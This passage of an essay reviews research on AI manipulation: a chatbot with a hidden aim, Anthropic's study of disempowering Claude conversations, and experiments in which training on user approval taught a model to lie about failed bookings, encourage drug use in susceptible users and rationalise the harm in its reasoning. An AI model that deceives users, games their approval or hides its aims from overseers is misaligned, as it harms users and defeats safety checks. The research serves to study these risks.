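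People can recognise clumsy manipulation. In early interviews with 12 volunteers, the AI's manipulation was often so obvious that they noticed it unprompted, and the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. Even people who saw the warnings mostly didn't confront the AI. They offered no resistance in about 40 percent of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5 percent, though they disputed its claims much more often.

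The experiment supports the view that manipulation depends on concealment, since exposing the AI's aim removed most of its influence. This is consistent with the strong effect of open persuasion about universal basic income, because an AI that openly argues for a policy has nothing embarrassing to reveal, unlike one that pretends to give disinterested financial advice. The result also suggests that Anthropic's disclosure test for Claude is a good one, at least when the AI knows its own aim.

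The researchers didn't show false warnings to people talking to an honest AI, so we don't know whether such warnings would have made them reject good advice just as readily. The warnings also relied on the AI's own record of which tactic it had chosen, because nobody could identify the tactics reliably from the text. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, and their agreement ranged from 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI classifier agreed with them barely more than chance. Smith and colleagues are right to call a reliable detector an open problem, since even people who study manipulation disagree this much about which replies contain which tactics.

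#### Users who ask for it

In ordinary use, chatbots usually haven't been given a hidden aim. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The team, half of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for what they call situational disempowerment, which is broader than manipulation. A person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

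A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations without the researchers reading them, and in a validation test over 95 percent of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's. It found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 cases daily. Severe risks to people's value judgements and actions were rarer. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

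In conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, Claude seldom invented things. More often it confirmed what users already suspected, such as that relatives and government agents were conspiring against them. In other conversations, users asked Claude to judge whether a partner was abusive, or had it write messages that they sent to the partner unchanged. Some regretted it afterwards, with remarks like "it wasn't me". Signs that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values appeared in 0.018 percent.

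In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment were rated thumbs up more often than average. So were conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Approval was below average when users had acted against their values, but this is partly true by definition, because the researchers identified many of these cases by the user's regret.

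Sharma and colleagues can't say whether the same people would have preferred a more careful answer, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody saw an alternative. They also looked at one conversation at a time, so they would have missed most later regret. Still, the ratings are evidence against using approval afterwards as a test of manipulation. Letting people set their own standards would not have protected these users, because many of them asked for the answers they got.

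Most of these cases don't count as manipulation under accounts that require an intention or a hidden aim. The user often initiated the influence, and it wasn't hidden. The conversations still threaten people's capacity to direct their own lives, so an AI could avoid manipulation in those senses and still fail to respect self-government.

### Does training on human approval teach AI to manipulate?

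If people approve of answers that mislead them, training an AI on their approval may teach it to mislead. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. The model talked to other language models that played users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained it to produce more of what these simulated users liked and less of what they disliked, then repeated the process with the new version.

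The conversations took place in four settings:

- In therapy talks, the users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking failed, the model learned to say that it had gone through, because the users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.
- When users were unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying cigarettes, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
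- On political questions, it learned to agree with the user, however extreme their views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. This is partly unsurprising, since Williams and colleagues had set up the users to reward it, and they admit that the third setting in particular was unrealistic. But they then changed the therapy talks so that only a few users would reward bad advice. Even when just 2 percent would, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

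A simple example shows why it helps so little that such users are rare. Suppose 98 out of 100 users give a thumbs up only to honest advice, and the other two give one only to manipulation:

| What the model does | Thumbs up from 98 sensible users | Thumbs up from 2 susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Manipulates everyone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Manipulates only the susceptible users | 98 | 2 | 100 |

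Training favours the last row if the model can tell the users apart. It would also be easy to overlook, because someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. In the actual experiment, the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users did no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Attempts to fix the problem worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training did not help much, even when it made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. The researchers also had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. This reduced some of the bad behaviour, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about the booking and instead began to talk users out of travelling.

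Williams and colleagues repeated the main result with larger models from a different family, but none of their experiments used real users. They cite a study from the same period by Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the real people who judged their answers to factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues consider this harder than misleading users, since a model usually knows less about a paid judge than about its own users.

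#### Evidence since 2024

Political persuasion experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025 add some evidence from real people, although the reward was a change of opinion rather than approval. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. They then had chatbots write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and send the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open-source chatbots 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked the system to prefer false claims.

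Sharma and colleagues ran a more direct test on a preference model, an AI that developers train to score answers as people would and then use to train chatbots. Theirs was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts, such as requests to confirm a belief or make a decision, that were likely to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt 32 times. The replies that the preference model scored highest were about as disempowering as the rest.

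This result is milder than the one with simulated users. A preference model of this kind doesn't seem to push a chatbot strongly towards disempowering people, but it doesn't push it away either. Choosing among 32 answers is also a weaker test than full training, because it can only select behaviour the chatbot already shows. The users' ratings were less neutral than the preference model, so a company that trained directly on thumbs-up ratings could get a worse result.

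The same team found that the share of user-rated conversations that carried a risk of disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether the models or the users had changed. For instance, more people may have started to confide in Claude, or the people who leave ratings may have become more vulnerable.

#### Manipulation without a plan to manipulate

The training experiments fit the accounts based on incentives. Carroll's earlier theoretical work had shown that an AI could gain by changing the people who judge it, and the experiments with Williams showed a real model learning to exploit such people. The results also fit the account by Pepp and her co-authors, in which manipulation doesn't require an intention. The model learned to encourage susceptible users because doing so earned their approval, whatever the model or its developers had in mind.

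Accounts that depend on intention have more difficulty. When the trained model could write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's good, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. It was also often willing to deceive people, supposedly for their benefit. Written reasoning may not show how a model reaches its answers, so this doesn't prove that the model meant well. But a developer who searched that reasoning for an intention to harm would rarely find one, and an AI that believed its own excuses could also pass a test of whether it was comfortable disclosing its methods.

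The booking assistant's manipulation is particularly hard to recognise from what it says. After the researchers filtered out its lies, it might ask a traveller whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. A considerate friend could ask the same thing. What makes the assistant's question manipulative is that the booking has failed, and the assistant learned to ask it because travellers who change their minds don't complain.
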